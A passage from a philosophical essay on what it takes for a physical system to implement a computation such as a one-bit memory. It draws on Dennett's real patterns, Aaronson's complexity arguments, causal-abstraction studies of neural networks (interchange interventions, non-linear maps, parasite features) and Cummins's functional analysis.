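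The criterion ranks rival interpretations but doesn't set a maximum length. It can also produce ties. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout, so that high voltage means 0 and a pulse on $S$ writes 0, gives a second interpretation of the latch that is as short and as faithful as the first. The latch is a one-bit memory under both interpretations, but the criterion doesn't determine which bit it is holding.

### Patterns in dots

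Millhouse's criterion draws on an older idea about what makes a pattern real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked in what sense beliefs are real, and began with the simpler case of printed dots. He used one program to print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Across each row, the program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so that the rows together formed five black squares. It also added random noise, more to some frames than to others.

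Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, which is still shorter. In the noisiest frame, this method is no shorter than sending every dot. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The website Geometry Matters shows a similar series by Millhouse of six 65 KB images with increasing noise. They compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

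Giving each frame a name, such as "F", does not avoid the need for 900 bits. Dennett argues that a general system needs a name for every possible frame, and the longest names then take 900 bits. For the same reason, calling the rock's list "mapping M" does not make the mapping one letter long.

Dennett's larger example, the Game of Life, is closer to implementation. It is a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and one could build a universal computer from enough gliders and other such groups. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine that includes such a computer would take about $10^{13}$ cells. Streams of gliders can serve as the computer's tape, which is its memory. If the computer is playing chess,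 somebody who knows which groups of cells stand for which moves can predict the next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. The key to the symbols is short compared with what it lets someone predict, and Dennett compares the search for it to a cryptographer's work on new ciphertext.

Dennett measures the length of a description of the data, whereas Millhouse measures the length of the mapping. Nobody can recover from "state 1" whether the latch's voltage was 0.8 or 0.9, so "state 1" isn't a compressed record of the voltage. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's view that simple high-level models are compressed representations of a system's detailed behaviour. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) instead considers how hard it is to interpret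 a system faithfully as having the pattern, and argues that if the system has it to a high degree, a short program will compute the interpretation.

### A scale that tests for primes and a waterfall that plays chess

A short mapping can still perform the whole computation itself. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah imagines a weighing scale and a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before. Every selection of weights has a different total, so the pointer shows which weights are on the scale. A weight on the scale stands for the binary digit 1 and a missing weight for 0, and the mapping assigns "prime" to the pointer's position whenever the total is a prime number. Under this mapping, the scale tests numbers for primality, and it would have given the right answer for selections that nobody tried.

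A program that tests for primes fits into a few lines, so this mapping is short, and it hardly grows as we add weights. The interpretation on which the scale adds is shorter still, so it would presumably rank higher by Millhouse's criterion. But we'd like to say the scale doesn't test for primes at all. Mallah's remedy is a limit on information much like Anderson and Piccinini's. The pointer violates this limit because it shows which number is on the scale, information that the answer "prime" doesn't give.

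Another remedy limits how much computing the mapping may do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) develops this remedy using the example of a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final states. Suppose we choose $n$ initial states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with final states $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and any rearrangement $\sigma$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$. If we label $s_i$ with $i$ and $t_i$ with $\sigma(i)$, the waterfall has "computed" $\sigma$. With suitable labels, $\sigma$ could represent a chess program.

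Aaronson points out that using the waterfall to choose a chess move would require an efficient procedure to encode the position as the waterfall's initial state, and another to read a good move off its final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such pair of procedures would solve the chess problem without the waterfall. More exactly, he conjectures that for every chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. He hasn't proved this, and a proof would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) accepts the conjecture as highly probable.

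Aaronson argues that every computational problem assumes a reasonable notation. The waterfall argument does too, because a perverse notation for the waterfall's states could already contain the best move. Factoring would likewise be trivial if people always wrote numbers as products of primes, but nobody takes this to show that factoring is easy.

Computer scientists had to decide how weak a mapping must be when they defined the hardest problems among those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem counts as hardest if we can translate all the others into it. But if the translator may itself use polynomial time, it can solve the original problem, so every problem in the class counts as hardest. The usual fix is to limit the translator to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's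 length, which is too small even to hold a copy of the input. Aaronson concludes that a claim of equivalence between chess and a waterfall has content only if we can show it with a method too weak to solve either problem. The same applies to the scale, because a polynomial-time mapping could test for primes itself.

Engineers impose a limit of this sort in *reservoir computing*. They feed a signal into a complicated system, which they do not adjust, and train only a simple read-out, often a weighted sum. If the read-out is too simple to do the task alone, a good result shows that the system contributes something. Kirby (2009) argues that this technology gives the dispute about Putnam's theorem a vivid new context.

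The one-bit memory takes so little computing that limiting the effort allowed has little effect. But Aaronson's question, whether the object is of any use, still has a clear answer. Suppose somebody knows the mapping but not which inputs the object received. She can name the last write every time if she has the latch, but without it she can only guess, and no amount of computing will make her right more than half the time. In the rock's case, she can answer from the list with or without the rock. A mapping fixed before the random inputs came can't contain them, however long it is. So length matters most for mappings that people find afterwards, which in organisms means nearly all of them.

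### Scattered and scrambled stores

Ordinary computers seem to need complicated mappings. Millhouse reports in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* that Joslin argued in 2006 that features such as virtual memory cause serious problems for any account that requires a mapping. Millhouse adds that Joslin's examples also suggest a counterexample to the simplicity criterion. A program with virtual memory refers to its data by virtual addresses, which the computer groups into pages. The operating system moves pages around to make room, so an item may be in one chip now, on a disk a second later, and then in a different chip. If there are a million pages and it takes 20 bits to specify each location, a list of the locations takes 20 million bits for a single moment. The list needs a new entry whenever a page moves, so it grows as the program runs, as the rock's list does.

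Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity, and that these cases may even give reasons to prefer simplicity criteria to the alternatives. The computer has to find its own data, so it keeps a table of where each page is, and this table is part of its physical state. The mapping could therefore be a short rule, "look up the page in the table, go to that location and read what is there", which stays the same when pages move. The rock has no such table, so its mapping must contain the equivalent of one.

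Software makes the mapping longer. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, an essay about theories of consciousness, notes that engineers build logic gates from electrical components, machine code on logic gates, programming languages on machine code, and applications on programming languages. A mapping from the physics to the application has to describe every layer. Since we can apply one mapping after another, their lengths add rather than multiply, and the total doesn't depend on how long the program runs. The total could still be millions of bits, so a criterion with a fixed maximum length might exclude a word processor on an ordinary laptop.

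A mapping can be simple in at least three senses: it can be short, quick to run, or easy to find. Suppose a disk encrypts everything it stores with a standard cipher and a 256-bit key, which it keeps in a separate chip. The mapping consists of a fairly short program plus the key, and it runs in a fraction of a second. But it is practically impossible to find without the key, because the disk's contents look random and there are $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, keys to try.

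Dennett mentions a milder case, the "random" number generator in most computers, whose output looks patternless although a few lines of code produce all of it. Aaronson revised his essay to add a related point, which he credits to Gil Kalai, that an efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist even if finding it is computationally intractable.

The disk surely has a memory, because it returns every file correctly to its owner. Neither its Kolmogorov complexity nor the running time is a reason to deny this. How hard a mapping is to discover depends on the investigator's position, so a biologist who fails to find a short mapping from a cell's chemistry to a stored bit hasn't shown that none exists.

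The length of the key matters for another reason. Suppose the key is as long as the file, and the cipher flips each bit of the file where the key has a 1. Then for any text of that length, some key turns the contents of the disk into that text. Someone who chooses the key after seeing the file can find a play by Shakespeare on the disk, or a shopping list. The rock's list has the same problem. A 256-bit key doesn't allow this, because the possible keys yield at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible files of a million characters. If one of those keys produces a million characters of readable prose, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation.

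### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of the computer $U$, which amounts to the choice of a programming language. If $V$ is another universal computer, we can run its programs on $U$ by putting an interpreter for $V$ in front of them. Therefore

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is roughly the length of the interpreter and is the same for every $x$. For a mapping of a billion bits, an interpreter of 10,000 bits is negligible. For the latch, whose rule took 160 bits, it could easily reverse the ranking.

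Somebody could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the rock's list. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* says that one can compress an otherwise incompressible message if the compression algorithm is large and already contains much of the information. The interpreter for such a language has to include the list, so it takes about 800 bits for the 1,000-step run and about 800,000 for a run of a million steps. In any language chosen beforehand, the voltage rule therefore has a shorter description than the list once the run is long enough. But the inequality doesn't determine how long that is, or which language to start with.

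Aaronson discusses the same weakness in his own field. A theory of how effort grows with the size of a problem does not, strictly speaking, apply to perfect chess on an ordinary board, because that takes a constant number of steps, about $10^{60}$. He answers that experience has shown such absurd constants to be rare. But that experience comes from problems that computer scientists have studied, and it may not hold for mappings from living cells to one-bit memories.

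The length of a rule also depends on the words we use for the physics. "Above 0.5 volts" is short because people have a word for voltage and instruments that measure it. The same rule would be very long if we could only describe the positions of individual electrons. Dennett observes that if we group the dots of a noisy frame in fours and write each group as one base-16 digit, the pattern of squares becomes almost impossible to see. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* argues that observing a system by a different method, or more or less finely, can change both the number of states it appears to have and the complexity of the class of machine needed to describe it. It concludes that neither sort of complexity is an objective property of the system. Counting a system's parts wouldn't help, since *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* points out that a system can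 be divided into parts in different ways.

For the latch, the causal condition partly answers this objection. The next gate in the circuit responds to the voltage and not to where each electron is, so voltage is more than a convenient word. A creature with different senses would also have to keep track of voltage, under whatever name, to predict the read-out. This is a reason to prefer a language whose basic terms are the quantities the system's own parts respond to. In an organism, though, an investigator may not yet know which quantities those are.

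The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions a measure that partly avoids programming languages. The physicist James Crutchfield looks for the smallest model that predicts a whole class of signals as well as is possible from the signal alone. Tossing a coin is enough to model coin tossing, even though a particular record of tosses has no short description. For a one-bit memory under random inputs, the smallest such model has two states, as the table does. The result still depends on which signals we choose to observe.

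Bennett (2024) gives a more general version of the objection in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*. Bennett argues that simplicity is a property of a model's form, while generalising to new cases depends on its function, and that any link between form and function depends on interpretation. Simplicity and generalisation need not be correlated in theory, although Bennett grants that they are in practice.

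### What a short mapping is worth

The most cautious view is that simplicity only makes a mapping useful. Dennett describes two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of the patterns is real. *Computation in Context* (2024) similarly holds that a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, a particular way of regarding the system, and that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing one scheme over another.

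At the other extreme, simplicity might be part of what makes the attribution true. *Really Real Patterns* leans this way, since it ties the existence of a pattern to a short program and defends a stronger realism than Dennett's. But suppose a chip has a million one-bit cells, and its maker has reversed the wiring in a random half of them, so that low voltage means 1 in those cells. A list of the reversed cells takes a million bits. Yet the read-out wiring corrects for every reversal, so the chip returns what its user wrote, and it would be odd to say it has less of a memory than a regular chip. The mapping becomes short if it may refer to the wiring ("reverse the value wherever the wiring does"). As with the page table and the key, the system does its own decoding, which seems to matter more than the length of our description.

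When a computation takes real effort, a limit on the mapping does seem to be part of what makes it true that a system performs it. The scale doesn't test for primes, because whoever reads the pointer has to do the testing. The limit is on the effort of applying the mapping, and has little to do with the mapping's length.

Length is better understood as a matter of evidence. A theorem that Leslie Valiant published in 1984, which Aaronson discusses in connection with machine learning, explains why. Suppose the true rule belongs to a finite class $H$ of candidates, and we test them on cases drawn at random from the same source as the future cases. After

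$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

tests, the probability is at least $1 - \delta$ that every candidate that has passed them all is right in at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of future cases. There are fewer than $2^{161}$ rules of at most 160 bits. If we want at least 95 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence, about 2,300 tests are enough for them. For rules of up to a million bits, the formula asks for almost 14 million.

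Short rules need less testing because there are fewer of them, so it is less likely that any wrong one passes by luck. The theorem doesn't assume that simple rules are more likely to be true. A bad choice of language also does less harm here, as long as the investigator makes it before seeing the data. It may leave the true rule out of the class of short rules, but then usually no short rule passes.

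McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, denies that compression is evidence of anything in the world. How well a pattern compresses a set of data depends partly on the noise, and the noise comes from other causes. By changing those causes, we can make a bogus pattern compress the new data better than the real one does. He doesn't think prediction helps either, since every pattern is present in every set of data at some level of noise, and any cut-off for the noise would be our choice. He concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real. In one of his examples, oceanographers find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level: an overall bulge due to the Earth's rotation, large hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and smaller variations due to tides and currents.

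This objection is strong against inferring structure from a single set of data, but weaker against a mapping that must first be causally faithful. Editing the tape distinguished the latch from the tape recorder that ran beside it, which neither compression nor passive prediction could do. A short mapping makes it credible that the results of such experiments extend to interventions nobody has tried.

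How strongly successful tests support a mapping depends on how many mappings the investigator was prepared to accept. They support the 160-bit rule because it came from a small class of mappings. If a computer instead adjusts a million numbers until the mapping fits, the class is enormous, and a few thousand successful tests may show little more than that the method is flexible enough to fit them.

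## Causal mappings tested on artificial neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks routinely fit mappings with many adjustable numbers. Such a network is a program that turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through several layers. Each number in a layer, called a *neuron*, depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Nobody designs the steps between input and output, so a researcher trying to learn how a trained network gets its answers is in much the same position as a biologist studying a mouse.

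Researchers have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain, though. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine that we could record all the activity in a brain and change any part of it at will. We can already do this with an artificial network, limited only by computing power. We can read every neuron, set it to any value and repeat the run exactly. If it's still unclear what the network implements, the reason isn't missing data.

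### Intervening below and above

The usual method is *causal abstraction*, which turns causal faithfulness into an equation. Let $L$ be a causal model of the physical system and $H$ a causal model of the abstract description. A function $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a function $\omega$ does the same for interventions. If $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ stands for everything that happens in the system under the intervention $i$, the condition is

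$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. We can intervene on the system and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the abstract machine, and the results must agree. Millhouse's criterion included a similar equation, but only for interventions on the inputs. This one also covers interventions on internal states.

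For the one-bit memory, $L$ is the latch with its switch and $H$ is the table. Suppose the latch has received write-0 and is waiting. We force $Q$ high and $Q'$ low, release them and close the switch. The output wire goes high, which translates as "1". If we instead translate the intervention first, it becomes "put the machine in state 1", and the table also gives "1" for a read in state 1. A mapping to the idle tape recorder beside the latch fails the condition, because editing the tape doesn't change the output.

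Nobody knows in advance which values of a neuron in a large network make sense, so researchers take them from another run. An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the system on both, copy the value of some part from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. For the latch, the base could be "write-0, wait, read" and the source "write-1, wait, read". If we copy the voltages of $Q$ and $Q'$ during the wait, the base run should end in "1". The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the system and the abstract machine give the same output after corresponding interventions.

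A trained network may spread one quantity over hundreds of neurons, each of which also carries other information, so there is often no single neuron to copy. An *alignment map* $\varphi$ deals with this by translating a layer's list of numbers, $h$, into a new list of the same length, in a way that can be undone. We swap some positions in the new list and translate back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(D\,\varphi(h_{\text{source}}) + (I - D)\,\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

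Here $D$ keeps the positions we want to swap and sets the others to zero, and $I - D$ does the opposite. The network then continues from $h'$. *Distributed alignment search* keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $\varphi$ until the swaps produce the abstract machine's outputs. Most researchers allow only linear maps, often just rotations, partly because a quantity that a linear map can extract from a layer is probably also easy for later parts of the network to read out.

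The method had an early success with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within each pair, same or different, matches across the pairs. Chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not been shown to. An obvious algorithm judges each pair and then compares the two judgements. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments on a network trained for this task. No groups of neurons corresponded directly to the two judgements, but rotating a layer revealed them.

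### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\varphi$ to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a few further assumptions, if $\varphi$ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. Without some restriction on $\varphi$, the definition therefore rules out almost nothing.

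One condition is that the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are. A second is that no layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same numbers in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this second condition almost surely holds for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, when their weights are random and their numbers have unlimited precision. Third, for every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's neurons must produce that output. Finally, the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.

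The proof constructs the map $\varphi$ so that each position in the new list identifies the whole input by itself. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. In an uninterrupted run, all the positions identify the same input. After a swap, one position identifies the source and the others identify the base. No uninterrupted run produces such a list, so the proof can choose where $\varphi^{-1}$ sends it. It chooses a state of the layer from which the network gives the output that the algorithm requires for that base and source.

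To write this map down, someone would have to work out the required output for every combination and choose a state that leads to it. The map is a list of answers, like the one under which a rock runs the one-bit memory, except that this one satisfies the causal equation for every interchange intervention.

The proof resembles Chalmers's construction, in which adding a tape recorder and a dial makes a device that only outputs zeros implement a prime-tester. In a network that loses no information, every layer already contains a complete record of the input, and its unused states can replace the dial. Unlike Chalmers's construction, the theorem also covers algorithms with several separate variables. But it doesn't defeat his requirement that each variable have a separate physical region, because $\varphi$ mixes a layer's neurons before dividing them up.

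### What the fitted maps could do

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They compared no recoding, linear maps, and non-linear maps built as reversible neural networks of various sizes.

The experimenters began with the two-pair task and a small three-layer network that solved it more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply in the third layer, as though the separate judgements were available only in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the judgements therefore depended on which maps the experimenters allowed. The most powerful map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network, whose weights were still random.

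In the second, more realistic task, a language model reads a text that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the name. The Pythia models tested had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, untrained models of every size reached 100 per cent accuracy under interchange interventions.

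The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so it doesn't cover the 100 per cent result. That result also doesn't describe how an untrained network behaves without intervention. If the base and the source are the same text, the swap changes nothing, $\varphi^{-1}$ undoes $\varphi$, and the network gives the same useless answer it would have given anyway. So swaps between different texts can succeed every time in a network that can't do the task.

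Flexible maps sometimes failed. For the two-pair task, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect their non-linear map was too small. The difficulty of learning these maps applies to this algorithm and not to the ones that non-linear maps matched almost perfectly, though Geiger and colleagues cite it as if it were general. More importantly, a map for the name task worked on texts it hadn't been trained on, but its accuracy was low when the test used names absent from the training texts.

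Trained networks may still implement the algorithms in question. Weaker maps become sufficient as training proceeds, so training probably builds something that the algorithm describes. Sutter and colleagues share a similar intuition about the linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. The experiments do show, however, that a powerful map can achieve high accuracy even on a network that can't perform the task.

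### Moving the restriction to explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the liberal notion of implementation. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations and are willing to leave that class unrestricted. Even a strange translation gives a form of control, since it specifies which operations on the system will have the effects the algorithm predicts, one variable at a time. They doubt we could ask for more if we cared only about one fixed behaviour of one system at one moment.

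We want to know what the system will do in cases we haven't observed, or after it has learned something else. Suppose a child succeeds at the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the two-stage algorithm. If she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the explanation predicts that she will also succeed with arrows. If she fails, we should conclude that she judges sameness only in some narrower domain. Geiger and colleagues therefore hold that a good explanation needs a mapping that predicts new cases, and that which mappings do so may differ between kinds of system.

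Geiger and colleagues illustrate a drawback of their liberal notion with a circuit that computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. A separate part of the circuit computes a judgement about the first pair, but nothing else uses its output. The two-stage algorithm is still an abstraction of this circuit under a suitable translation. But to "set the first judgement", we have to replace the function that computes the final answer. The intervention itself makes the answer depend on the first judgement, as the algorithm describes. Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation, and think our reluctance to do so comes from our sense of what a good explanation is.

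Demanding prediction moves the triviality result, much as Schweizer did when he separated what a rock implements from what needs explaining. This is an improvement because we can test predictions, as the maps that failed on new names show. But someone still has to decide which new cases matter. The same procedure passed with new texts and failed with new names, and the demand for prediction doesn't determine which result should count.

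A larger map might also pass the test with new names. If it learned to recognise the orders ABAB and ABBA for any names, it could steer an untrained network to the right output every time, because the map itself would contain the algorithm. In an interchange intervention, the map helps produce the output, so the result depends on the network and the map together, just as reading the sand without losing the bit depended on both the bucket and its reader. We can remove the map's contribution by predicting what the network does when nobody intervenes. The untrained network fails this test at once. Geiger and colleagues also report some success with predictions about undisturbed models. In a study that used only linear maps, locating a model's internal variables helped to predict whether the model would handle unfamiliar variants of a task correctly.

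Their reply works for claims about what a system will do, but less well for claims about which part does it, since two mappings can predict the same undisturbed behaviour in every case and still assign the same role to different parts.

### Linear maps and parasite features

Requiring maps to be linear would exclude some real memories. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, trained to repeat a series of symbols, which requires storing the whole series. Some of these networks store each symbol as a direction in the space of neuron values, and its position in the series as an order of magnitude. No linear map separates the stored items, even though the network repeats them.

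Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The model is given an extra neuron that is $-1$ when the subject is a man and $+1$ when the subject is a woman. The neuron's output is connected to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a linear map can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

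We can check this with numbers. Let $g$ be the value of the extra neuron. Let $n$ be a quantity the model really uses for the verb, $-0.5$ for singular and $+0.5$ for plural. Rotate the two by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{g + n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{n - g}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The base text is about one man, so $g = -1$ and $n = -0.5$. The source is about one woman, so $g = +1$ and $n = -0.5$. If we take $u$ from the source and keep $v$ from the base, both equal $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, and converting back gives $g = 0$ and $n = +0.5$. The verb changes from "is" to "are", though both subjects are singular and nothing in the model responds to $g$.

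Sutter and colleagues call a variable of this kind a *parasite feature*. It needs one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. The map connects these directions, but the network doesn't. They found parasite features in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, and they admit that causal independence is hard to define precisely for a network.

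In the thought experiment, we can expose the parasite just by watching the model, because a text about one woman still gets "is" when nobody intervenes. The latch and its idle tape recorder are a harder case. Let $q$ be the latch's bit and $t$ the last write on the tape, which always agree in normal operation. We recode them as $u = t$ and $w = t \oplus q$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, so $w$ is normally 0. To change $u$ from 1 to 0 while holding $w$ at 0, we must change both the latch and the tape, and a read then gives "0". So $u$ passes every interchange test, even though we can read its value from the tape alone. It also correctly predicts the undisturbed outputs for any sequence of inputs.

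"Setting $u$" makes two physical changes, and the effect comes entirely from the change to the latch. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give a two-bit example of the same form. After a recoding, the intervention "set the first variable to 0" becomes "copy the second variable's current value into the first", which no longer sets a fixed value. They start with a system's variables divided into blocks, one for each abstract variable, and ask which recodings preserve every abstraction built on those blocks. They find that such a recoding can make any reversible change within a block and can move variables to new positions, but it cannot mix blocks. A recoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

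The recoding above mixes the latch with the tape. If we treat them as separate blocks, we have to edit the tape without changing the latch, and the output then stays the same. This is close to Chalmers's demand for separate regions, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to choose the blocks. A circuit diagram shows where the latch ends and the tape begins, but a layer of a trained network often has no such boundaries.

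Parasite features are especially a problem for claims about memory, because many things both keep a trace of their past and respond to the present. A tree's rings record old droughts, and the pores in its leaves open and close. We could define a variable that combines ring width with whatever signal closes the pores. Changing this supposed record of drought would then change the tree's response, even if the rings themselves had no effect on the pores.

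### States a system never enters by itself

In the example with the verb, the swap left the gender neuron at 0, a value it never has in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions commonly produce states that don't occur naturally. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, both on the disc's edge, we get $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same happens for almost any shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and all three moved the networks' states away from their natural distribution.

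An intervention that puts a network into an unnatural state is harmless if the difference affects nothing that happens later. It is a problem if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and that happens to produce the expected output. The intervention may also change some other behaviour that nobody thought to check. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A deviation that doesn't affect the final output may still matter to someone who wants to know what a particular layer does.

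The latch shows how such a test can mislead. Suppose it is in state 0, with $Q$ low and $Q'$ high, and we copy only $Q$ from a latch in state 1. Both wires are now high, which never happens while the latch is holding a bit. When we stop holding $Q$ high, the circuit settles unpredictably in one state or the other. If it settles in state 1, a read gives the expected "1", but only by chance, so we have to copy $Q$ and $Q'$ together.

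To partly remedy this, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the map, which keeps the altered states closer to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty reduced the deviation without making the interventions less accurate. A modified version improved results on unfamiliar cases in artificial tasks. The penalty wouldn't expose the tape recorder, though, because changing the latch and the tape together produces a state that the system often enters by itself.

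### Controls for a flexible map

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also treat alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. They try to determine whether two networks use the same method without first specifying the method, and they tested their procedure on networks whose methods they already knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They converted each program into a hundred different networks and compared the networks' internal states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

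A biologist can rarely check a method in this way, because nobody knows a mouse's mechanism in advance, but she can use a control. Suppose she fits a flexible map to recordings from a mouse that got a shock in a particular cage, then uses the map to choose which neurons to stimulate, and the mouse freezes in a harmless cage. The map may have found the stored trace of the shock, or it may have linked a trace that plays no causal role to neurons that cause freezing whatever the mouse remembers. As with any mapping, it helps if she chose the map from a small class and fixed it before the test. Here the test circumstances should also differ from those she used to fit the map. She should also run the whole procedure on mice that never got a shock. If they freeze just as reliably, her success with the first mouse is no evidence of a memory.

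## Finding what a part does in an unfamiliar system

The experiments on artificial networks began with a candidate algorithm and a complete list of neurons, but a biologist studying an unfamiliar organism has neither. She has to choose a capacity to explain, decide where the system ends and what its inputs and outputs are, divide it into parts, intervene on the parts, and check that the parts, organised as she proposes, would produce the capacity. Some of this depends on her choices, and the rest depends on facts about the organism.

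### Breaking a capacity down

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that functions explain the capacities of a larger system. For example, we mention the heart's pumping to explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. Many philosophers had assumed that we state a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. Cummins rejected this, since the heart's pumping didn't put it in the chest.

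Some capacities follow directly from a general law. A submerged block of wood rises when we let go of it, because the water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the water displaced, and the block weighs less than that. In other cases we break the capacity down into simpler ones. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task, and they do the tasks in a certain order. Cummins held that talk of functions belongs with explanations like the one for the assembly line. On his definition, a part $x$ has the function of doing $\phi$ in a system $s$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the capacity of $s$ to do $\psi$, if and only if

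1. $x$ is capable of doing $\phi$ in $s$, and
2. $A$ appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of $s$ to do $\psi$, in part by appealing to the capacity of $x$ to do $\phi$.

In the latch, $\psi$ is holding a bit, and $\phi$ is the simple operation of a single NOR gate. A gate by itself does not hold a bit, and the analysis explains how two gates can if each feeds the other.

An investigator can choose any capacity for $\psi$, and the same part may have a function relative to one capacity but not another. But her choice doesn't determine whether the system has that capacity or whether the part can do what she attributes to it in the analysis.

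She can also start the analysis before she has found any parts. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* distinguishes explaining a system's capacity by other capacities of the whole system from explaining it by what the system is made of. Cummins's example of the first is a cook who can bake a cake because he can follow each step of a recipe. We might similarly explain a slime mould's ability to avoid ground it has covered by saying that it can leave slime and withdraw from slime. Both are capacities of the whole organism, so we can give this explanation without knowing where in the organism anything happens.

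### Clouds and heart sounds

One objection is that this definition assigns functions too freely. Few people would say that clouds are for making rain, but Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of biology, pointed out that the definition seems to give them that function, because the water cycle can keep rivers full and the clouds' rain is part of how it does so.

Cummins's article doesn't discuss clouds, but it considers a similar case. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together the parts produce a "circulatory noise". The heart can beat at various rates, which explains why the noise can vary in tempo. All this is true, yet it seems wrong to conclude that the heart's function is to throb audibly. Cummins replied that an analysis is worth having to the extent that

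- the simpler capacities are less sophisticated than the one they explain,
- they differ from it in type, and
- the organisation that connects them is complex.

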